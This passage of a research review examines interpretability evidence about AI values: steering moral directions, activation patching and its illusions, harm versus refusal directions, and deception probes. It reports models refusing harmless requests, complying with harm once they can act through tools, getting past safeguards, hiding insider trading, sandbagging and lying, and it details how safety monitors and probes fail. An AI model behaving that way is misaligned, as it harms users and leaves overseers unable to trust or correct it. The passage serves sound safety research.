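A direction can be useful for steering even if it is a weak detector. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the residual stream at the last prompt position in one layer. They scaled it to a fraction ρ of the typical activation length at that layer, with ρ between −0.20 and 0.20, to make the size of the change comparable across models. The prompts came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, on which people use a 1-to-5 scale to rate statements about topics such as compassion or obedience.

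The researchers measured the average rating implied by the model's probabilities, not the answer it would give:

S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

If a model gives ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, S is 4.1. If steering changes these to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, S rises to 4.3, but the most likely answer is still 4. So S can rise steadily without the model changing its answer.

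For each foundation in each model, a straight line was fitted to S at seven values of ρ. In 68 of the 70 cases, the line sloped upwards and explained at least 90% of the variation in at least one layer. For example, pushing along the care direction raised the care rating, and pushing the opposite way lowered it.

Post-training had opposite effects on the slope in different model families. It raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. At the post-trained Mistral's slope, the strongest push raised its rating by about half a point. In the four Qwen models, post-training reduced the slope to between a quarter and half of its earlier value.

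Yu and colleagues also tried to break the foundations into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. In one Llama model, some care features responded to text about physical suffering and others to text about emotional distress. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them, but some labels fit loosely. For example, one "authority" feature responded to polite expert advice about clearing clutter. Steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction gave a steeper slope than steering with the direction itself in 17 of 20 cases, across four models.

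A push that disrupted the model might also shift its ratings, so they tested steered models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. In the 11 models checked, pushes of up to 0.20 along the foundation directions lowered accuracy by at most 2.25 percentage points. The check is meaningless for one of them, the post-trained Qwen3-30B, which scored only 26% before any steering, when guessing gives 25% and its base version scored 76%. Both failures among the 70 cases came from this model, so the scoring method may not suit it. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, feature steering lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary direction, so some of its larger effect on ratings there may come from disruption.

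### How much the slopes prove

Yu and colleagues steered at every layer, then kept the layer with the steepest upward slope among those with a good fit. This selection makes 68 out of 70 less impressive. A small push often has a nearly linear effect whatever its direction, so the main requirement is that the slope be upward, which a random direction would meet about half the time at any one layer. If a model's many layers amounted to only five independent tries, a random direction would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%, the same rate as 68 out of 70. Random directions would probably have shallower slopes, but the paper reports no steering with them for comparison.

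The 68 results also lack the discriminant check that Xu and Sun recommend, because they cover only each direction's effect on its own foundation's ratings. Loyalty and authority are the pair most likely to fail this check, because the activations of all 14 models barely distinguished Reddit posts about loyalty from posts about authority.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues is better evidence that the directions carry moral content, because they did not choose the layer to suit the outcome. They built a direction from authority scenes towards care scenes and chose its layer using the moral questionnaire. They then kept that layer while steering the models through a different survey, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two composite scores,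 64 of 84 slopes had the predicted sign, compared with 42 expected by chance. The composites overlap with the individual values, so these are not 84 independent tests. The push was also predicted to make models more liberal on a single question about political views, but only 4 of 14 became more liberal, while four did not move and six became more conservative.

It is less clear what adding the direction changes inside the model. The care direction points towards scenes in which someone is hurt or mocked, yet adding it makes the model rate caring as more important, so it probably doesn't represent approval of what happens in those scenes. In the toy formula from the first section, U = r − k·s, adding the direction may raise s, the harm that the model represents, without changing k, the weight it gives to harm. If so, ratings that rise as more of the direction is added would be mild evidence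 that k is positive, at least while the model fills in a questionnaire.

A model that rates compassion 5 out of 5 might still leave a leaking boiler unrepaired to save the landlord £2,000, and Yu and colleagues did not test choices of that kind. It is also unclear what slope a committed model should have. A shallow slope could mean that the model's commitment is stable, that its rating is already 4.9 and has almost no room to rise, or that it is indifferent to suffering. We therefore can't tell from the changes after post-training whether Llama became more caring or Qwen less.

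Steering also can't show that a model normally relies on a direction, because adding a direction can change answers even if the model doesn't otherwise use it. Testing for reliance would require removing the direction, as Reblitz-Richardson did in OLMo-2 7B. The extra damage to text about the matching foundation grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding the directions produced a dose response, but neither experiment had a random-direction control.

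Base models already have these directions, which is the most awkward finding for certification. A base model has learned to continue both sermons and fraudsters' emails, and nobody has trained it to commit to any of the views it can reproduce. If committed and uncommitted models are equally likely to have a care direction, finding one doesn't change the odds that a model is committed.

### From abstract values to choices

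A model's choices are better evidence of its commitments than its ratings are. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on abstract descriptions of values and then used the probe directions to steer hypothetical decisions. They studied ten values in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the values, such as equality, integrity and courage, are plainly moral, while others, such as rest and satiety, are not.

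For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model expanded each sentence into a short interpretation, and GPT-4o scored every word of the result from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. A linear probe learned to predict these scores from the outputs of one layer's MLP, using 720 of the 800 interpretations. Zhang and colleagues then tested the probes and the steering at three levels of abstraction:

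| What the model reads | Question | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| An abstract description of the value | Is the text related to the value? | None on average |
| A story about a concrete event | Is the text related to the value? | Judgments follow the push |
| A scenario with two options | What would you do? | Choices follow the push |

At all three levels, and in all six models, probes scored higher on text about their own value than on text about other values. Transfer to stories is the most informative part of this result because it makes it less likely that the probes only detect the value's name. GPT-4o had to use that name in every relevant training sentence, but a story about children deciphering a hidden diary need not contain the word "curiosity". The result for decisions is weaker because the probes were run on an analysis the model wrote after being asked to consider the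 story purely in terms of human values, and such an analysis may well name the value.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering failed on abstract descriptions because abstract values are "stable representational anchors". They also point out a simpler explanation, that the model was already nearly certain about most of these texts. They had removed near-certain texts like these from the stories and scenarios, but not from the abstract descriptions. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of answering yes, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.88. But if half the texts start at 0.999 and half at 0.001, they move to 0.9999 and 0.007, and the average stays at 0.50. The same change in log-odds could therefore produce the whole asymmetry between abstract descriptions and the other texts, even if abstract values were no more stable than anything else.

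One scenario comes close to testing commitment. Llama3-8B must imagine that it has promised to help its best friend prepare for a crucial job interview, and that a manager then asks it to stay for a client meeting that could lead to a promotion. The model chose the meeting without steering and kept the promise when steered along the integrity direction. Anyone who took the existence of that direction as evidence of integrity would have been wrong about the model's unsteered choice.

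Three things limit what the choices can show. The prompt for writing scenarios required that neither option have obvious negative moral connotations, which rules out temptations such as ignoring a gas leak. The prompt also made option A the one that reflected the value, so a direction that favoured the answer "A" would look like one that favoured the value. Finally, some of the directions seem to make the model treat a value as relevant rather than endorse it. In one story, a scientist persists with a ridiculed theory out of ego, and the narration explicitly rules out courage as her motive. When steered along the courage direction, Qwen3-8B judged the story to be related to courage.

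### Swapping activations between inputs

When steering, a researcher chooses how much to add, and the result may be an activation that no real text would produce. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes its values from the model's own runs. The researcher runs the model on a source input and records an activation. They then run it on a base input and replace all or part of the corresponding activation with the recorded one. To replace only the part along a direction v of length 1, the formula is

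h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Suppose the first number in an activation encodes danger and the second encodes price in hundreds of pounds. A rattle that costs £300 to fix gives (0, 3), and a leak that costs £2,000 gives (1, 20). Swapping in the leak's value along (1, 0) turns the rattle's activation into (1, 3), which represents a dangerous fault that costs £300 to fix.

What makes this a strict test is that the researcher must predict the result of each swap. A claim of causal abstraction says that an algorithm with named variables describes what the network computes. In the landlord example, the algorithm might be "order the repair if the fault is dangerous or costs less than £100". Replacing the danger variable, while keeping the price, should then have these results:

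| Base (keeps its price) | Source (supplies danger) | Decision on the base alone | Decision on the source alone | Predicted after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle, £300 | Leak, £2,000 | Leave | Order | Order |
| Leak, £300 | Rattle, £50 | Order | Order | Leave |
| Rattle, £50 | Leak, £2,000 | Order | Order | Order |

The pair with the £300 leak and the £50 rattle is the most revealing, because a direction that only copied the source's decision would get it wrong. The model orders both repairs when it reads the messages normally, but the swap should make it leave the fault alone. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

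The altruism experiment described earlier was a swap of this kind, replacing features in a generous run with their values from a selfish run. Yu and colleagues did not run one for the moral foundations, nor did Zhang and colleagues for their ten values. The direction for such a swap could come from a difference in means, but researchers often train it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction until swapping along it produces the predicted outputs. Because DAS optimizes for those outputs, it can find directions that produce them for the wrong reason.

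### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can make the output change as if the model used a piece of information, even when the swap has created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The problem can arise with only two numbers. Suppose one component of the repair model computes these two:

- The first is 1 for a dangerous fault and 0 for a harmless one, but nothing later in the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected.
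- The second is 0 for every real message, but later layers would respond if it changed. They call such a direction dormant.

Let the component's push towards ordering a repair be twice the second number. A leak gives (1, 0) and a rattle gives (0, 0), so the push is 0 for both, and danger has no influence on the decision through this component. Now copy different parts of the leak's activation into the rattle's:

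| Part copied from the leak | New activation | Push towards a repair |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Part along (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Part along (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 |

Swapping along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) copies half the difference in danger from the first number into the second. The model then leans towards a repair, although a real leak would not have this effect through this component. Training a direction to produce an effect would yield this diagonal.

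Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and GPT-2 correctly predicted "Mary" as the recipient. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names and measured how much of the correct name's lead in log-odds disappeared after a swap. A loss above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

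| Part swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Copying the MLP's whole activation did not help the wrong name at all, but copying just one direction of it removed almost half of the correct name's lead. The MLP's last step compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on anything that follows. Most of the direction's effect depended on its part in these disconnected dimensions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem. This counts in favour of the foundation directions, which come from the residual stream.

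In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and several co-workers, who had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and call these cases facts about how networks distribute information. They also show that a good direction can fail the check in the last row of the table. The toy network that Makelov and colleagues used to introduce the problem has a third number that does carry the signal, yet removing the disconnected part of that number's direction takes away 80% of its effect too.

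Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence. Swapping along the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half of the correct name's lead, even if the answer stays the same.

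Wu and colleagues are right that the check is unreliable. But certifying a moral commitment requires knowing whether danger normally influences the decision through this component, and in the two-number example, swapping the whole activation gives the correct answer. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general test. They prove that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up, approximately, to the effect of swapping the whole. In the example, the two diagonals contribute 1 and −1, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect.

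This happens often with trained directions. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a direction trained with the usual DAS objective moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input. They conclude that a larger effect is not by itself stronger evidence that a direction carries a concept. Choosing the layer with the steepest slope, as Yu and colleagues did, also favors large effects, though far less strongly than training does.

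### Mappings that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but a model might store a variable in a more complicated form. More flexible mappings between the activations and the algorithm could capture such variables. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes uninformative if there is no limit on flexibility. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, some mapping matches the two with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

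The proof relies on different inputs producing different activations. An unrestricted mapping can therefore work like a lookup table and assign each input a new activation that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. Suppose the repair model orders every repair in an evaluation because it detects that it is being evaluated. A sufficiently flexible mapping could still match it perfectly to the algorithm "order the repair because the tenants are in danger".

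Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used the task with Mary and John on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear mappings were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

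The same dispute arose over powerful probes, and the replies are similar. One reply is to require that the mapping work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would generalise. But they tested their mappings for random models on held-out sentences, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough. For the repair model, the test would need new kinds of fault and new wording.

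The other reply is to allow only linear mappings, which excludes lookup tables but assumes that models store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption, reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly. This support is limited because most of the research that looked for such variables assumed linearity from the start, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

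## Recognising harm and acting on it

In the landlord example, a model could represent the carbon monoxide leak as dangerous and still leave the boiler alone. The best-studied real case of this gap is refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so researchers can measure how far a model's activation lies along a harm direction (its harm reading) and compare that with whether the model declines or helps.

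### From one direction to two

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed differences in mean activation between harmful and harmless instructions and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one for the benefits of yoga, which a model declined by saying that yoga can be dangerous.

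The model may have given that answer because the vector made it represent yoga as harmful, or because the vector pushed it towards the words of a refusal, including a reason. The instructions used to build the vector can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models refused nearly all the harmful ones and accepted the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that close the user's turn. At each position, they checked whether the activations for these mistakes were closer to the average for correctly refused requests or for correctly accepted ones.

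| Request | Closer to, at the end of the instruction | Closer to, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the first position, the last instruction token, cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the second position cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues derived a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. The choice of token matters a lot, since they found the harm pattern at the last instruction token but not at the tokens next to it.

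Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues solved this by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with these examples:

| Request in the question | Vector added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harm direction | Certainly |
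| Make a cake | Refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harm direction, reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal direction | No |

The most telling result is in the last row, where the refusal direction made the model deny that making a bomb could cause harm. A vector representing harm should not do this. The harm direction produced refusals in the ordinary set-up but "Certainly" in this one, so it does more than favour certain words.

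A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' blog post about this work, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. In reply, one of the researchers conceded that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words, and left open whether models have any representation of declining to answer. If the direction does work shallowly, it reflects what a model is about to say and may not represent a decision to withhold help.

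Later work mostly supports the separation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found distinct harm and refusal directions in five model families, though only at some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also describes the two representations as "partially distinct". Refusal looks less unified than it did in 2024. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

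### Whether the harm reading survives compliance

Zhao and colleagues found that for some requests that got past a model's safeguards, the refusal reading had dropped while the harm reading stayed high. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions reversed their behaviour but barely changed their harm readings. In the toy formula U = r − k·s, the fine-tuning left s alone and changed something like k. A certificate based on the harm reading would have applied equally well to the model before and after fine-tuning.

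Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard flags requests that the model internally represents as harmful, so it might detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. On requests that used persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen requests.

The main challenge comes from Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne prepared 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, with the same aim in each. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer wording, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297, so the indirect versions were not simply milder requests.

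Karne used Zhao and colleagues' method to measure harm readings, in standard deviations above ordinary harmless requests. Refused requests averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording, while answered ones averaged 1.2 to 1.5. The answered requests were closer to harmless requests than to refused ones, the opposite of the pattern in the first table. Karne also rebuilt Latent Guard and set it to flag 1% of harmless requests. It caught 66% of the indirect versions that the model refused and 24% of those the model answered.

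Many of these failures are therefore failures to recognise harm. The harm reading may also partly measure how bluntly a request is worded. Karne took the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect wordings in Qwen3Guard, another screening model, and added it to the activations of requests that Gemma had answered. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, and a difference computed from harmless requests alone had nearly as large an effect. The repair model's harm reading could be much lower for a tenant who writes that the alarm in the hall keeps chirping and everyone has a headache than for one who describes the same leak using the words "carbon monoxide".

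Chua and colleagues' results suggest that Zhao and Karne are describing different kinds of request. They compared three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B's safeguards. The first left the harm reading high and lowered the refusal reading. The second, which rewords the request, lowered the harm reading and raised the refusal reading, yet the model still complied. The third lowered both. The rewording result is also a problem for using the refusal reading to measure the model's decision.

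They then read activations during the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. Harm readings recovered strongly for the first two types of attack and moderately for the third. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising harm while it writes. The evidence for recognition is weaker than it sounds, because they built the direction for this test by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a harmful answer ought to score high. But the result shows that a model can keep producing harmful help while a probe detects the harm in its activations.

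### When the model can act

The studies so far measured what models say. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools that could carry them out. When the researchers told the models to act, refusal rates fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The table shows four of the models. Its last two columns give the AUROC of a harm direction taken from the conversations.

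| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools visible, told to reply in prose | Refused when told to act | Harm AUROC, conversation | Harm AUROC, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% | 0.947 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% | 0.944 | 0.913 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 0.937 | 0.894 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 0.911 | 0.825 |

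A loss of information about harm doesn't explain the drop in refusals. Qwen3-32B's AUROC fell by only 0.03 while its refusal rate fell by 67 percentage points, whereas Gemma-4-12B's AUROC fell by 0.09 and its refusal rate by 16 points. Rodríguez and colleagues also compared refusal rates at matched harm readings. In all eight models, the reading at which the model refused half the time was higher with tools than in conversation. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 points higher in conversation than with tools.

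They took their harm direction at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, and it closely resembles their refusal direction. Its AUROC could therefore partly come from the requests that the models still refused. But this can't account for the AUROC of 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B. If the 9.6% of harmful requests that the model refused scored above every harmless one, and the rest scored no better than chance, the AUROC would be only 0.096 + 0.904 × 0.5 = 0.55.

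A bigger concern is that the researchers measured compliance differently in the two settings. In conversation, a language model judged the replies, whereas with tools the researchers checked whether the model had called the relevant function. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, and leaving it on might change the result. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here of a gap between recognition and action, because the outcome is an action and the drop appears in every model. A commitment should hold across situations, but these models became more willing to help with harm when they could carry it out themselves.

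Behaviour can also improve while recognition of harm stays largely the same. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. Harmful output fell sharply, even when the researchers had disabled refusal, while the ability to detect and explain harm stayed largely intact. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. At first, the edited models often refused even to explain or classify harmful requests, and the researchers had to bypass those refusals to show that the abilities remained. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the removed weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they form the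 whole mechanism.

### Tracing a probe score instead of a word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tried to separate recognition from output at a finer scale. They started from attribution graphs, which trace a model's next word back to the internal features that produced it. To build one, researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output as a sum of a few features:

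MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active, and b is a constant. The researchers then hold the attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed at their values for the prompt. Every remaining path is linear, so they can calculate how much each feature contributes to a chosen number at the end. That number is usually the model's score for the next word. Palit and colleagues used a probe score instead:

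S = θ·x

where x is the residual stream at one layer and θ is the probe direction, in this case a difference in means. A feature's direct contribution to S is fᵢ(dᵢ·θ), and it can also contribute indirectly by activating later features. The graph keeps the features that account for most of the total.

With both graphs for a prompt, the features fall into three groups. In a two-number example, let the probe score be the first number and the word's score the second:

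| Feature | Adds to the residual stream | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | Probe only |
| B | (0, 4) | Output only |
| C | (2, 2) | Both |

The probe score is 5 and the word's score is 6. Removing A lowers only the probe score, to 2, and removing B lowers only the word's score, also to 2. Removing C lowers both.

Palit and colleagues removed each group in turn from Gemma-2-2B, using 50 prompts per concept, and recorded how often the most likely next word changed.

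| Features removed | Toxicity score | Words changed | Truthfulness score | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

They conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on distinct and causally separable circuits. But the toxicity result, in which more than half the score disappears without changing a single word, would be expected even if the two systems overlapped heavily. Probe-only features are chosen partly for contributing little to the next word, as with A in the example, so removing them was likely to leave the words unchanged. This was not guaranteed, because the graphs are approximations and the removals were real.

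The shared features are a better test of separation, and they show considerable overlap. For toxicity, removing about 166 shared features changed 38% of the words and lowered the score more than removing about 190 probe-only features did. For truthfulness, removing the shared features eliminated 93% of the score and changed 67% of the words. Removing even the probe-only features changed a quarter of the words. Palit and colleagues also didn't run a control that removed random features. The output-only group for toxicity had about 347 features, and we don't know how many words would have changed if they had removed that many at random.

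The toxicity score is also a poor measure of whether a model recognises harm. The training data paired toxic sentences with politer versions, and two first-layer features explain much of the score. One responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. The probe may therefore be detecting offensive vocabulary, which a model can easily process without using it to choose the next word.

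That next word is rarely a decision, either. In one of Palit and colleagues' examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform", and the model may predict "removed". Whether a feature changes this word is weak evidence of whether it would change an order for a boiler. Their replication used Llama-3.2-1B, which is even smaller. Removing probe-only features again lowered the toxicity score without changing any words, but removing shared features changed 78% of the words and raised the score. The truthfulness probe in that model was only 55% accurate, so its results provide almost no evidence about truthfulness.

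### Evidence about the link

A model can give harmful help even when a probe shows a strong harm reading, so a certificate would need evidence about how the representation behind that reading affects the model's choices. For the repair model, an evaluator could plot the share of faults for which it recommends or orders a repair against its harm reading, with a separate curve for each situation. Suppose that at a reading of 3, the model recommends the repair 95% of the time when it only advises the landlord, but orders it 40% of the time when it controls the budget. A certificate that stated only the reading would not show this difference.

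These curves would still show only a correlation, because a message's price or tone might affect both the reading and the choice. Swapping the danger component between messages and measuring the effect on the repair order would test the link more directly.

Training can strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful text activated the harm and refusal directions together, in the prompt and during the answer. This cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The same training also taught the models to write explicit refusals to harmful requests, so the coupling may not account for all of the reduction.

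Refusal is also the wrong response to many moral situations. A repair model that recognised the danger but declined to deal with the message would leave the tenants exposed to carbon monoxide, even if its recognition of harm was perfectly linked to refusal.

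## Deception and test-awareness probes checked on models with known traits

Researchers can check a refusal probe against a model's behaviour, because refusals are visible. They can't check a probe for moral commitment this way, because nobody knows which models have one. Deception and awareness of being tested are closer to moral commitment than refusal is, and researchers can still check probes for them. They can instruct or train a model to lie, or to signal when it recognises a test, and then see whether a probe detects it. Both traits also matter for certifying moral commitments, because either can make a behavioural evaluation misleading.

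### One pair of instructions

Much of the later work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's training data. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, then insert the same statement as its answer in both cases. They discard the last five tokens of each statement, leaving text such as "The blue whale is the", which does not yet reveal whether the statement is true. They train the probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model received.

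Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in more realistic scenarios. In one, a model playing a trading bot hides its insider trading from its boss. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. They reported that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as these, and that it detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

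In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all responses. When they set the threshold from whole-response scores instead, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

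Pooling can set the threshold too low. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, while two responses each consist of a single token scoring 0.9. A threshold just above 0.1 flags only two of the 9,802 tokens, far fewer than 1%, but it flags both short responses, which are 2% of all responses. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

The probe also fails in ways that recalibration can't fix. It sometimes flags honest responses, and follow-up work found that it often flags fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues trained it with the original instructions on Gemma 2 9B, and its mean AUROC across ten test datasets was 0.689. On one set of questions that pressure a model to contradict facts it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score higher than lies.

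They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer explained 2.7%. The mean AUROC rose to 0.721 with the best single pair of instructions, and to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset from a list based on types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The second figure is an upper bound, because they picked the pairs by their test scores.

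Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So lies are easy to separate from honest answers within one dataset, but it is hard to find a direction that works across datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes the same weakness in detectors tested on Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of several types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Someone certifying a model wouldn't know in advance which type of lie to look for.

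### When a false statement is a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers testing deception probes lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to accomplish something. Chughtai had earlier worked on the original probe.

Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex, as when a stick insect misleads predators without trying to. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. To distinguish this from intentional deception, researchers would need to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

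Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. The insider-trading test tells the model that it is a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may treat the whole exchange as fiction. In a different test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard whom the President questions about a security breach. It wrote "I snap to attention" and described its posture and gaze before giving a false assurance.

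A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief, then its statement "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

Labelling errors add to these problems. One part of Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a dangerous biology question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is asked innocently. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with 34% of the answers behind examples labelled as lies, compared with 13% for those labelled honest. If the checking model were right in all those disagreements, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

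Researchers who train a model to lie still need to check what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, but its beliefs may not change to match. Training the model to hide the lie makes its belief harder to verify. Cooney and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because researchers can include a lie in a test only if they can already detect it in some setting, so tests never include the hardest cases.

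This problem is harder for moral commitment. Smith and colleagues think of beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which any two help to predict the third. Biologists can infer what an animal believes from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, both beliefs and desires are uncertain. If the repair model orders a new boiler, it may be protecting the tenants, or it may want to save money but believe that someone is checking.

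### Models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms of seven types, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, and denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, or invented citations about AI safety. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

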